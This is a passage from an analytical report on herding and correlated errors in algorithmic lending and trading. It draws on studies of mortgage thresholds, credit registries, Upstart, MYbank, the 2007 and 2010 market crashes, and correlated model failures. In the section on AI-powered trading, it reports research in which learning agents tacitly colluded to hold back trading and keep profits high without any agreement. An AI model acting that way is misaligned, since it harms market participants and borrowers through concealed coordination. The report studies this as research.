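American mortgage lenders relied on a common signal, the FICO score, long before machine learning spread. The score summarises a person's credit file on a scale from 300 to 850, and many lenders came to use 620 as a dividing line. Keys, Mukherjee, Seru and colleagues (2010), in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, compared subprime mortgages on either side of that line. Lenders found it easier to sell loans to investors if the borrower scored 620 or more. Among the loans they sold, those just above the line defaulted about 10–25% more often than those just below it, although a higher score should mean less risk. Keys and colleagues concluded that lenders took less care over loans they could easily sell.

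Bubb and Kaufman (2014), in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, dispute the cause of the jump in defaults at a credit score of 620. In the 1990s, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac advised lenders to look harder at applicants below that score. Lenders who followed the advice would screen out more risky applicants below 620 than above it, whether or not they planned to sell the loans. In some groups of loans, Bubb and Kaufman found that defaults jumped at 620 but the share of loans sold did not.

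Their explanation seems better and more relevant to herding. Many lenders changed how carefully they checked applicants at the same arbitrary credit score because they had the same guidance. Borrowers with scores of 619 and 621 are almost equally risky, but lenders required different amounts of proof from them. This is good evidence of a shared decision but much weaker evidence about system-wide losses, since it only compares loans near one threshold.

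*The Failure of Models that Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) examines a case closer to system-wide losses, the subprime mortgages that lenders packaged and sold between 1997 and 2006. Investors saw a few facts about each loan, such as the credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. As selling loans became more common, lenders increasingly set interest rates on those facts alone and ignored other information they could have gathered about the borrower. When Rajan and colleagues applied a default model fitted to the earlier years to later loans, it predicted too few defaults, especially among borrowers for whom the ignored information mattered most.

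An invented example shows how an accurate model can go wrong in this way. Among applicants with a given credit score and loan size, two-thirds have secure jobs and a 5% probability of default, and one-third have insecure jobs and a 15% probability. While loan officers check jobs and refuse the second group, the recorded default rate is 5%. Once they stop checking and lend to both groups, the true rate rises to 8.3%, but a model trained on the old loans still predicts 5%. Every investor who uses the model therefore underestimates the default rate for the whole class.

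The episode combined a shared error with a feedback loop, because lenders' behaviour had changed the relationship the model had learned. These lenders also had a motive to stop checking, since someone else would bear the losses. Falling house prices contributed a good deal to the later crisis too, and would have caused heavy losses even with better models. Rajan and colleagues show that common default models failed in a predictable direction, but they do not measure how much of the crisis that failure caused.

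### Withdrawing credit together

A lender may call in a loan to a firm it considers sound if it expects other lenders to leave. Suppose a firm owes money to two lenders and both loans fall due. If both lenders renew, the firm's PD is 4%. If one demands its money back, the firm must cut production and its PD rises to 40%. As for the lender in the first section, renewing pays only if the PD is below 10%. If q is the chance that the other lender leaves, the firm's PD is

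4% + 36% × q

This is more than 10% once q exceeds one in six. Each lender then does better to leave, even if both think the firm would be fine if they stayed.

Argentina's central bank unintentionally tested this in 1998. Its credit registry recorded each borrower's debt to every lender, along with the lender's rating of the borrower, from 1 (safest) to 5. Banks could see one another's reports only on borrowers who had recently owed more than $200,000 in total or had a rating of 3 or worse. The limit kept down the cost of distributing the data on magnetic tape. In April 1998 the central bank announced it would switch to CD-ROMs and include almost all borrowers, which would open the records of about 540,000 more firms and individuals. The records would go back to January, so they would include ratings banks had given without expecting rivals to see them.

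The first disc came out late, on 20 May, with about a quarter of the January entries, and the data for January to March were not complete until October. For about five months, lenders knew that rivals would soon see their ratings but had learned little or nothing from their rivals' ratings.

*Public Information and Coordination* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) used this delay to separate lenders' fear of how other lenders will react from the effect of new information. It compared firms that had owed $175,000 to $200,000, whose records were about to open, with firms that had owed $200,000 to $225,000, whose records were already open. Changes in the economy should have affected both groups alike.

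If a lender had already given a firm a poor rating, the firm's debt to that lender fell by 15% in the month after the announcement. The rate at which these firms defaulted rose by 13 percentage points. Debt fell only if the firm had other lenders, and it stayed down even when the registry later revealed that the others had rated the firm more highly. Those ratings should have reassured a lender that was reacting to information alone.

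The effect extended beyond firms with poor ratings. On average, lending to firms whose records became public fell by 8% and was still down two years later, again only among firms with several lenders. The firms became less likely to get new loans and concentrated their borrowing among fewer lenders. The usual theories of information sharing predict the opposite, because lenders should be more willing to lend to a stranger when they know more about it. In the published version, Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2011) conclude that public information makes it harder for lenders to coordinate and pushes more firms into distress.

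This is strong evidence that lenders' expectations about one another can cause defaults, but not that credit registries are harmful overall. Hertzberg and colleagues measured the effect on small and medium-sized borrowers near one debt limit, and they cite research finding that countries with registries have more lending. The bankers in the study also used their own judgement rather than a common scoring model.

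A common model might have a similar effect without a registry, because a lender's own score would help it predict its rivals' decisions. In the earlier example of a firm with two lenders, suppose one lender's model flags the firm, but its loan officer knows the flag is a mistake. Each model wrongly refuses 10% of good applicants, so if the two models' errors are independent, there is a 10% chance that the rival's model has also flagged the firm. The firm's PD is then 7.6%, and the loan officer can renew. If ρ is 0.5, the chance rises to 32% and the PD to 15.5%, so the loan officer should refuse a firm they know to be sound. Nobody appears to have tested this on real lenders, but it follows from the reasoning that the Argentine study supports.

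Farboodi and colleagues describe a market in which refused borrowers move on to lenders that charge more, and every good borrower eventually gets a loan. But a firm with a debt due next week may not have time to keep looking.

### When a vendor tightened for many lenders

Upstart, an American company, runs a lending platform for banks and credit unions. Upstart (2020) told the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau that its partners share one underwriting model, which learns from every loan on the platform. The model determines who is approved and at what interest rate. Each partner still sets its own credit policy, including its minimum requirements, loan sizes and target loss rate, so two partners can treat the same applicant differently. Upstart (2023) reported 92 lenders on the platform, up from 42 a year earlier.

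In one of two documented episodes in which the model became stricter, the third quarter of 2022, Upstart (2022) was approving about 40% fewer applicants than it would have a year earlier, and interest rates for those it approved were about eight percentage points higher. The model was only part of the reason, since market interest rates had risen and many partners had themselves cut lending or raised prices. Upstart attributed the partners' caution to "loss aversion" in an uncertain market.

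The second episode, in 2025, shows the model's behavior more clearly. According to Upstart's *UPST Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), the company's index of economic stress on borrowers rose slightly in July and August. In response, the model approved fewer applicants and raised interest rates. Conversion fell from 23.9% in the second quarter to 20.6% in the third. A funding shortage can't explain the fall, because available funding from banks and credit unions was at a record high. The index then fell back, and the company saw no material weakening in consumers' credit. Its chief executive, Dave Girouard, said the model was "maybe overreacting", but that this was better than underreacting. Paul Gu, the chief technology officer, attributed the tightening partly to economic volatility and partly to the model's design and chance variation in the data (sampling variance). He expected changes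 to the calibration method to halve the unwanted monthly swings.

The conversion rate is an imperfect measure of strictness. Upstart's *Form 10-Q* (2025) defines it as the number of loans divided by the number of genuine rate inquiries, so it also falls if fees rise or borrowers turn down their offers. The quarter's 428,056 loans came from about 2.08 million inquiries, which would have produced about 497,000 loans, or 69,000 more, at the previous quarter's rate. But applications had grown by over 30% in one quarter, partly through marketing, and the new applicants may have been riskier or less committed. The model also raised rates because borrowers were repaying early, which reduces the interest a loan earns but has little to do with default.

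American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025) quotes an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies who found Upstart's explanation confusing and at odds with the overall market. If other lenders were not tightening, refused applicants could probably borrow elsewhere. Upstart (2025) also reported that its conversion rate was still above the 16.3% of a year earlier and that total lending had grown by 80% over the year.

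The 2025 episode is therefore a real but small example of a shared decision. One model responded to a brief signal, partly because of noise in its own data, and lending through a platform used by many banks fell short of expectations. There is no sign that this caused defaults, and the reported figures cover the whole platform, so they don't show how far each lender's approvals fell. The inputs Upstart described in 2020 included credit files, education and employment history, so the episode provides little evidence about network signals beyond the counts in credit files.

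Pape (2026), in *Who loses when Upstart becomes its own lender?*, reported in August that Upstart's national bank would replace partner banks as the platform's main originator, while the investors who buy its loans would keep their role. Fewer lenders would then share the model, but it can still misjudge the same borrowers. The loss would fall on Upstart's bank and whoever bought the loans.

### Defaults that lower the neighbours' scores

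Network signals give defaults a way to spread that ordinary credit scores lack. In Tobback and Martens's payment-based scoring method, a client's score rises with the share of their payment links that lead to defaulters. Suppose lenders use this score alone and refuse anyone above 10%. One defaulting neighbour with a link weight of 1 then disqualifies any client whose links have a total weight of 8 or less. If that client needed to refinance a loan, the refusal may cause a second default, which raises the scores of the client's own neighbours.

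How far this goes depends on

m = k × a × b

where k is the number of new neighbours each defaulter has, a is the share of them who lose credit, and b is the share of those who default because they lost it. Each default causes m more on average, each of these causes m more, and so on. If m is below 1, the total, including the first default, is 1 + m + m² + …, or 1/(1 − m). With four neighbours, half of whom lose credit, the results are:

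| Share who default after losing credit (b) | m | Total defaults for each initial one |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 2 |
| 40% | 0.8 | 5 |

Herding raises b. If only one lender in five uses the signal, a client it refuses can usually refinance with another, so b is close to zero. If all five use it, b is the share of firms that can't survive without a new loan. That share was about 10% in the earlier example of 1,000 firms that every lender refused, and it would be higher in a year when many loans fall due. The calculation probably overstates how far defaults spread in a real network, where firms share neighbours and a chain of defaults soon runs out of new firms to reach.

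The lower score may also be correct. A firm whose biggest customer has failed is in more danger, and Kim and colleagues found that defaults by large trading partners were strong warning signs. Each lender may then be right to withdraw, even if the lenders together cause defaults that they would have prevented by waiting. The case for withdrawing is weaker in a similarity network, where one neighbour's default does the other no direct harm and can lead to the other losing a loan only because the lenders' models link the two.

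Research on default cascades mostly traces how losses spread through unpaid debts rather than through credit scores. *A computational model of the effects of borrower default* (Katsamakas and Sanchez-Cartas, 2024) simulates a peer-to-peer platform on which 50, 100 or 150 small firms lend to one another. Once the firms have settled on whom to lend to, every firm that owes more than it owns defaults. Its creditors lose what they lent and may default too. The simulation repeats this process for 50 rounds.

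Larger platforms had proportionally more defaults, and in large networks almost a quarter of the firms could fail. Defaults were less common if the platform excluded risky firms from the start. They were more common if firms could insure one another's loans, because the insurers took on risks that would otherwise have stayed with the original lenders. Bringing in large companies as lenders made cascades less likely but left the platform dependent on a few of them.

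In Katsamakas and Sanchez-Cartas's simulation, default depends only on what a firm owns and owes, so no firm fails because a lender refused to renew its loan. The results therefore leave out the harm from cutting off a defaulter's neighbours. They do show a benefit of strict screening, since a firm with no loans from others can't pass its losses to them. A credit-scoring model that responds to neighbours' defaults could reduce the losses that spread through loans but increase the distress that spreads through refusals. No study appears to have measured which effect is larger, or to have isolated the distress that spreads through scores.

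### A lender that follows transactions instead of house prices

The best evidence that network signals are not just a source of shared error comes from MYbank, the online lender of Ant Group, the Chinese company behind the payment app Alipay. MYbank uses machine learning to lend to small firms without collateral. Its inputs include a firm's transactions and a network score, which measures how central the firm is in the Alipay network based on its payments and social interactions.

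Gambacorta, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Data, Collateral, and Implications for the Credit Cycle*, studied a random sample of more than two million Chinese firms that borrowed from both MYbank and traditional banks between January 2017 and April 2019. They estimated elasticities, meaning the percentage difference in credit that goes with a 1% difference in another variable:

| | MYbank credit | Unsecured bank credit | Secured bank credit |
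|---|---|---|---|
| City house prices | 0.055 | 0.209 | 0.58 |
| City economic output | 0.041 | 0.147 | not given |
| Firm's transactions | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

If these relationships held in a downturn, a 20% fall in house prices would coincide with falls of about 12% in secured bank credit, 5% in unsecured bank credit and 1% in MYbank credit. Unsecured bank loans also lack collateral and have terms very similar to MYbank's, so the lack of collateral alone can't explain MYbank's low figure. *Data vs collateral* (2020) controlled for firms' demand for credit and found that MYbank's lending was not correlated with local house prices or business conditions, but reacted strongly to transactions and network scores.

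Lending that doesn't depend on house prices weakens a familiar cause of system-wide losses. When house prices fall, homes are worth less as collateral, so banks lend less. Firms then invest less, the local economy weakens, and house prices fall further. Economists call this loop the financial accelerator. A lender that ignores house prices doesn't take part in it and may keep lending to good firms while banks lend less.

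MYbank's lending responds to firms' transactions instead of house prices. The elasticity of credit to transactions is 0.407 for firms that sell on Alibaba's e-commerce sites, on which Ant has the richest data, compared with 0.090 for shops and other offline firms. Most changes in a firm's sales are specific to that firm and average out over a large loan book, but a drop in consumer spending or a change in how a platform ranks its sellers can affect many firms at once. The published version, *Data versus Collateral* (Gambacorta, Huang and colleagues, 2023), acknowledges that this kind of lending may react more to changes in firms' business activity.

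A rough calculation shows how large the common swings would have to be. Suppose that house prices and the common part of transactions vary independently, and that the elasticities above apply to both. Total credit to online firms would then be as variable as unsecured bank credit if

0.055² × H + 0.407² × T = 0.209² × H + 0.12² × T

where H is the variance of house prices and T is the variance of the common part of transactions. The solution is T = 0.27 × H. Common swings in transactions would need to be only about half as large as swings in house prices, since 0.52² is 0.27. The comparison mixes estimates from different groups of firms, so the exact figure means little. It does show that a low elasticity to house prices is not enough to make total lending steady.

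The data can't show how large those common swings are. The regressions on house prices and output allow for a separate average level of credit in each period, which removes any shock that hits the whole country at once. They therefore compare cities with one another, but systemic risk depends mostly on what happens to all of them together. The sample also covers little more than two years, and Gambacorta and colleagues, some of whom worked for Ant Group, say a fuller assessment would need a whole business and financial cycle.

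The effect of a network score also depends on how many lenders use it. During the study, the traditional banks' lending followed house prices and MYbank's followed transactions, so they were less likely to cut credit to the same firms at the same time. A firm that lost its bank loan when property prices fell could still borrow against its sales. If the banks adopted the same network score, their lending might become less sensitive to house prices, but a firm whose score fell would have no other lender to turn to.

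## What algorithmic trading shows about machines acting together

Computers have traded shares, futures and currencies alongside one another for years, and exchanges record their trades to the second. Trading therefore offers better evidence than lending on what happens when many automated decision-makers act alike, including the losses that follow. None of this evidence involves credit scores or lending networks, and loans differ from shares in ways that limit what banks can learn from it.

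### August 2007: similar funds sell together

In August 2007, the press reported that some of the most successful hedge funds that picked shares by computer had lost 5–30% so far that month. These funds bought shares that their models ranked highly and sold short an equal value of others, meaning that they borrowed and sold those shares, hoping to buy them back more cheaply. A rise or fall in the whole market should therefore have had little effect on the funds' value.

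Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, had no access to the funds' records, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same type. Each day it buys the previous day's worst performers and sells short the best:

weight on a share = −(1/N) × (the share's return yesterday − the average return yesterday)

Khandani and Lo assumed that the long-short strategy used leverage of 8 to 1, or $8 of positions (half bought, half sold short) for every $1 of capital. Competition had eroded the strategy's profits, so by 2006 it needed about that much leverage to match the return it earned in 1998 at 2 to 1.

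| August 2007 | S&P 500 share index | Strategy without added leverage | Strategy at 8 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +2.42% | +0.50% | +2.01% |
| Tuesday 7 | +0.62% | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | +1.44% | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.95% | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +0.04% | +5.92% | +23.67% |

With leverage of 8 to 1, the strategy lost more than a quarter of its capital in three days, although the share index rose on two of those days. But the daily returns for the whole week add up to a loss of only 1.7%. A fund that halved its positions on Thursday evening would have earned half of Friday's gain and ended the week down about 14%.

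Khandani and Lo think that a large fund or a bank's trading desk closed out a portfolio in a hurry, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage investments. Selling the shares it owned pushed their prices down, and buying back the shares it had sold short pushed those prices up. Any fund with similar positions lost money on both. Many funds held such positions because their models had learned from the same price history and their managers used the same few commercial risk models.

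Leverage turned one fund's selling into the next fund's selling. Suppose a fund has capital of 100, with 400 of shares bought and 400 sold short, and another fund's trades move every price 1% against it. It loses 8, which leaves capital of 92 behind positions that still total 800. To get back to 8 to 1, it must close positions worth 64, or 8% of the total, and those trades move prices against other funds. If all the similar funds react in this way, the total price move is

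initial move / (1 − L × λ)

where L is leverage and λ is the percentage by which prices move when the funds close 1% of their positions. Suppose λ is 1/16. At 8 to 1, an initial move of 1% grows to 2% and costs the funds 16% of their capital. At 2 to 1, it grows to only 1.14% and costs them 2.3%, even though their models and holdings are just as similar. This may help to explain why the simulated strategy barely suffered in August 1998, when Russia's default ruined several bond funds. Khandani and Lo add that the share-picking funds were smaller then, and that fewer firms traded both bonds and shares.

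Friday's rebound suggests that selling, not news about the companies, had moved the prices. Khandani and Lo therefore blame the rush to sell rather than a failure of the algorithms. By making the same decisions, the funds could have moved prices this way even if none of their models was wrong, a possibility that a test of each model's accuracy would miss.

In a follow-up, Khandani and Lo (2008) used individual trades to date the selling more precisely. They found signs that funds had been closing positions since July. Their estimate of how far a trade moved the price rose by about 50% between 2 July and 26 July. They traced one burst of selling to 45 minutes on the morning of 1 August and a longer one to the morning of 6 August. They think some high-frequency funds that normally buy when others sell also began to withdraw on 8 August, which made the losses worse.

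Both papers rest on simulated portfolios, and Khandani and Lo call their conclusions tentative and speculative. They also allow that the selling may instead have begun when several managers separately decided to reduce risk, without knowing how many others held the same shares. Kyle and Obizhaeva left the episode out of their study of market crashes because no data exist on the size of the sales that set it off. The evidence for a chain of forced selling is good, but nobody outside the firms involved can say who started it or why.

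### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The Dow Jones share index fell by nearly 1,000 points on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, recovered quickly and closed down 348, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). The American regulators of futures and shares, who ran the official inquiry, had records that Khandani and Lo lacked. They focused on the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500.

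*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the inquiry's account. At 2:32 pm in New York, with the market already nervous, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. By 2:45 pm it had sold about 35,000 contracts, and buyers had almost disappeared. The exchange's automatic safeguard then paused E-mini trading for five seconds, after which the price began to recover. It was nearly back to its earlier level by 3:08 pm. In the meantime, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 other securities had gone through at prices at least 60% away from their levels a few minutes earlier.

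The 9% rule treated volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales. But much of the volume came from high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within seconds, trading the same contracts among themselves. According to the inquiry, as quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, these firms traded over 27,000 contracts in about 15 seconds but added only about 200 to their holdings. For that volume, a 9% rule would require selling about 2,400 more contracts. A borrower's degree can mislead in the same way if some lenders merely followed others.

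Kirilenko and colleagues examined whether high-frequency traders caused the crash. They had every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, by more than 15,000 accounts, and classed 16 of the most active accounts as high-frequency traders. They then estimated how holdings changed with the price each second, and tested whether this relationship differed during the crash. It did not change detectably for high-frequency traders while the price was falling, but it did for the slower intermediaries they call market makers.

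High-frequency traders did not start the selling, and there is no sign that they abandoned their usual strategy when it began. They also could not have absorbed it. While the price was falling, long-term investors sold about 34,000 more contracts than other long-term investors bought, but high-frequency traders and market makers together never held more than 6,000. Much of the rest went to traders who bought the futures while selling the underlying shares, which spread the fall to the share market.

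The high-frequency traders may still have made the crash worse. Shortly before the pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts that they had bought earlier, and the price dropped further. A strategy that usually does little harm can deepen a fall during a crash. The falling phase lasted only 808 seconds, so the test could have missed a modest change in behaviour.

The seller, Waddell & Reed, denied that its trades were disruptive, noting in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* that they made up only about 1% of the day's volume. But daily volume is a poor measure of the effect of selling 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, when the usual intermediaries would hold only 6,000. There may have been other causes too. Bart Chilton, a member of the futures regulator, concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit". American prosecutors later accused a London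 trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, of manipulating the E-mini market by placing large sell orders and cancelling them.

### Correlated algorithms in currency markets

The two crashes are poor evidence about ordinary days, because researchers chose to study them after something had gone wrong. *Rise of the Machines* (Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues, 2009) examines currency trading between banks and other dealers throughout 2006 and 2007. Its data cover most of this trading worldwide in three currency pairs, and record what people and computers bought and sold each minute.

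They split the trades into four types, according to whether a person or a computer posted the offer and whether a person or a computer accepted it. If offers and acceptances met at random, the share of trades between two computers would be

share of offers that computers posted × share of offers that computers accepted

For example, if computers post 40% of the offers and accept 50% of them, two computers should trade with each other in 20% of trades by chance. If they did so in only 12%, that would suggest that they often want to buy or sell at the same time, because two buyers can't trade with each other. Chaboud and colleagues found this kind of shortfall and concluded that the computers' strategies were less varied than people's.

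The 2009 version found no evidence that algorithmic trading caused larger swings in exchange rates. If anything, more algorithmic trading went with slightly calmer markets. The published version, Chaboud and colleagues (2014), used data going back to 2003. It again found highly correlated strategies, but no harm to market quality, "at least not on average".

The programs probably often made the same trades because they had correctly spotted the same mispricing. Suppose a euro costs $1.20 and a dollar costs 100 yen. A euro should then cost 120 yen. If it costs 119, every well-designed program will buy euros with yen, which pushes the price towards 120 until the opportunity disappears. Chaboud and colleagues found that algorithmic trading made such gaps rarer.

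The currency study is the best evidence here that correlated machines need not destabilise a market, and it covers far more trading than either crash. But an average over several years is weak evidence about rare events. Correlated trading could make a market slightly calmer on 999 days out of 1,000 and still make it much less stable on the remaining day.

### Experiments with AI trading agents

The programs in these cases mostly followed rules that people had written. Newer systems can choose their own strategies, which has revived worries about herding. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, warned in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that generative AI could "lead to herding behavior and the concentration of risk".

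An experiment published by the Federal Reserve later that year gives some reason to doubt this. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, tested large language models in classic laboratory herding experiments. In these experiments, each participant gets a private clue about an asset's value, sees what earlier participants did, and decides whether to buy or sell. The models relied mostly on their own clues and copied others less than human participants had. Hansen and Lee suggest that wider use of AI advice could lead to fewer price bubbles.

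The result depended on the instructions. By explicitly telling the models to maximise profit, Hansen and Lee could induce them to herd in cases where copying is profitable. The third lender in the earlier cascade also copies because it is profitable. A bank would presumably want its system to make money, so the result under these instructions may be the more relevant one. Liu, discussing the paper at a conference, noted that theory is also inconclusive, since computer programs may have fewer human biases or may reproduce them.

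The experiments also gave each participant a separate clue. Hansen and Lee's result is therefore reassuring about copying but provides little evidence about errors that lenders share because they use the same data.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, reached a less comforting result with a different kind of AI. Their simulated speculators have information about an asset's value and learn to trade by trial and error. If they all trade heavily on the information, the price soon reflects it and little profit is left. If they all hold back, they all earn more, but each could gain by trading more heavily. The programs learned to hold back without communicating or being instructed to cooperate.

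Dou and colleagues found two ways this happens, one of which is a price trigger. Suppose two speculators each earn 6 a round when both hold back and 4 when both trade heavily, while one that trades heavily alone earns 8 for that round. If the resulting price move sets off two rounds of heavy trading by both, the speculator that traded heavily first gains 2 and then loses 4. The programs need to see only the price, not each other's orders, but random trading by others must not disturb the price too much.

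The other way is a bias that the programs share because they learn by the same method. A simplified version of the learning rule is

new estimate = 0.8 × old estimate + 0.2 × latest profit

Suppose cautious trading always earns 5, while heavy trading is equally likely to earn 16 or lose 4, an average gain of 6. A program that correctly values heavy trading at 6 and then loses 4 will cut its estimate to 4. It then switches to cautious trading and gets no new results from heavy trading, so it can't correct the estimate unless it experiments. A gain of 16 would have raised the estimate to 8, but the program would have kept trading heavily until losses brought the estimate below 5. Programs that learn this way all tend to become too cautious.

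This result resembles the selective labels problem in lending. Lenders that try a new type of borrower, suffer an early default and stop lending to that type could all wrongly refuse the same borrowers without watching one another. This result may carry over to credit more easily than the other trading results because it requires neither speed nor a public price.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it implies a secret agreement, while Dou and colleagues say there was no agreement, communication or intent. This matters for competition law but not much for stability, since the profits and the less informative prices are the same whatever the behavior is called. A more serious limit, which Yang stressed in discussing Dou and colleagues' paper, is that the results describe how the programs behave once learning has settled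 down. Real markets may change before then.

Dou and colleagues' result also concerns profits and prices, not crashes. Its most direct implication for lending is that pricing algorithms might learn to keep interest rates high. That would harm borrowers but give lenders a larger margin to absorb losses.

### How lending differs from trading

| Feature | Automated trading | Lending |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Positions change within seconds or days | New offers can change overnight, but existing loans last months or years |
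| Price | Everyone can see recent prices | Most loans have no public price |
| Way out | Sell to someone else | Usually wait for repayment or refuse to renew |
| Leverage | A fund's creditors can demand cash within days | Capital rules limit lending as losses appear |
| Time before errors show | Often minutes or days | Often a year or more |

The E-mini crash took 36 minutes, too little time for a committee to meet. When a credit model tightens for a quarter, as Upstart's did in 2025, its owners and the lenders that use it have time to notice and overrule it. But a pause like the one that helped the E-mini market would not suit lending, because it could push firms that need to refinance into default.

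The lack of a public price protects lenders from the chain of losses that hit the funds in 2007. If one bank sells a loan cheaply, other banks don't have to record a loss on similar loans the same day. But public prices also help end a crash. Khandani and Lo think new investors may have spotted the bargains and helped cause Friday's rebound. When every bank wrongly refuses the same firms, there is no falling price to show outsiders that good borrowers are available. Lenders may even be put off, because a firm's low degree in a credit register looks like a reason to stay away.

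Refusing to renew a loan is the closest equivalent in lending to selling a share, but its effects are harder to reverse. When a fund sells a share in a panic, the price can recover by the end of the week. If lenders withdraw from a sound firm and it fails, they can't undo the failure by offering to lend again. This is the most important difference between the two markets, and it makes correlated withdrawal more dangerous in lending, even though it happens more slowly.

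The lesson about leverage also applies to banks, though the effects take longer to appear. Suppose a bank has loans of 100 and capital of 8, and must keep its capital at 8% of its loans. If it loses 2, its remaining capital of 6 supports loans of only 75. Unless it can raise new capital, it has to shrink its remaining loans of 98 by 23. If every bank has underpriced the same class of borrowers, they will all have to shrink at about the same time. Like the funds in 2007, a bank may not know how many others are in the same position, because it can't see their models.

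Errors also have longer to build up in lending than in currency trading. A currency program that misjudges the market can lose money within minutes, so its owner can switch it off while the damage is small. A bank that underestimates the risk of default may see nothing unusual for several years, while it and its rivals go on making the same kind of loan. Chaboud and colleagues found little harm from correlated trading, but their finding is weak reassurance about lending because they studied a market where mistakes become obvious quickly.

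## What studies of shared models show about shared errors

Trading records show that machines acted together, but they seldom show whether the machines were wrong. Researchers measure shared errors directly by giving several models the same cases and comparing the results with known answers. These studies bear on the second link of the chain, from shared signals to shared decisions. Little of their data comes from lending, and most of the recent studies test language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

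### Shared training data

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested whether models with shared components fail the same people. They measured

H = share of people whom every model fails / share expected if the models failed independently

If two models each fail 20% of people, independent failures would coincide for 4%. If both models in fact fail 8%, H is 2.

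The experiment compared models trained on the same records with models each trained on different records from the same dataset. It used four kinds of model, including logistic regression and boosted trees. Models that shared records generally made errors on the same people more often, although error rates were almost identical. Checking each model's accuracy would therefore have missed the difference. In census data, comparing racial groups would have missed it too, because the errors overlapped mostly by individual rather than by group. The pattern had exceptions, and the difference shrank as the training sets grew.

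One dataset described 1,000 German credit contracts. One model predicted whether a loan was good or bad and the other whether its amount exceeded 2,000, so the two did not represent rival lenders. Any wrong prediction also counted as a failure, so approving a bad borrower counted as much as refusing a good one.

H is meant to separate overlap from accuracy, but it still depends on accuracy. For two models that each fail a share p of people, H = 1 + r × (1 − p)/p, where r is the correlation between their failures. If r is 0.25, H is 2 when the models each fail 20% of people and 5.75 when they each fail 5%.

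Sharing a model had less consistent effects than sharing data. Bommasani and colleagues built several classifiers on a foundation model, a large model that developers adapt to many tasks. On photographs of celebrities, classifiers trained from scratch had more failures in common than those built on the shared model. Perhaps the foundation model's broader training kept the classifiers built on it from learning quirks of the celebrity photographs. In tests on text, a method that left 99.92% of the foundation model's parameters unchanged produced about as many shared failures as one that adjusted them all. Counting shared components is therefore a poor way to estimate shared errors.

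### Commercial systems that fail together

In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) compared three commercial systems on each of eleven datasets, using results from 2020 to 2022. Four of the datasets show the pattern. The third column multiplies the three error rates together.

| Task (dataset) | Error rates of the three systems | All three wrong if independent | All three wrong in fact |
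|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in faces (RAFDB) | 28%, 34%, 39% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| Spoken digits (DIGIT) | 22%, 26%, 47% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Sentiment of text (WAIMAI) | 11%, 15%, 18% | 0.3% | 6.5% |
| Spoken commands (FLUENT) | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 0.004% | 1% |

Unrelated systems can all fail on a case because it is hard, just as unrelated lenders can all misjudge a borderline borrower. Difficulty alone would explain the results only if about a quarter of the cases were some 3.5 times as error-prone as average, which Toups and colleagues consider extreme. All three systems also failed on some faces that human labellers found easy. The companies disclose too little about their systems for anyone to test whether shared data or components caused the shared failures.

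On 656 images of skin lesions, two dermatologists' errors overlapped more than those of two models, so replacing people with models does not necessarily make errors more alike. But the models' shared errors were concentrated among patients with the darkest skin, while the dermatologists' overlap did not vary significantly with skin tone.

Improving a model did little for the people whom every system failed. Cases that both rival systems also got wrong made up 27% of the errors a system could have corrected, but only 10% of its actual improvements. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's system corrected 78 cases in the WAIMAI data that all three systems had got wrong, but its new errors created 78 more such cases. If credit models improve in the same way, a lender with a better model will mostly start approving people who could already borrow elsewhere.

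### Language models with the same wrong answers

Language models are easy to test in large numbers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses two public sets of answers to multiple-choice questions. In the first, which covered 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In the second, which covered 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even if they came from different companies. The finding about accuracy fits the earlier formula for ρ, which rises as private errors shrink and shared ones remain.

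The 60% figure has no direct counterpart in lending. If two lenders both misjudge a good applicant, they always give the same wrong answer, because the only wrong answer is to refuse. The relevant measure is how often both lenders are wrong about the same person.

In a test on job applications, twenty language models rated how well each of 60 résumés matched each of 30 job descriptions. Each model's error was the gap between its rating and a person's. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the correlation between their errors was about 0.65. This probably overstates the models' shared error, because any mistake by the human rater affects the measured errors of both models.

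Kim and colleagues then simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Random ranking ignores suitability, though, so part of the gap may come from applicants who deserved no interview anywhere.

### Ten models, two opinions

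By the earlier formula for lenders' estimates, the average of n models is typically off by σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). For m independent models it would be σ/√m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent models:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

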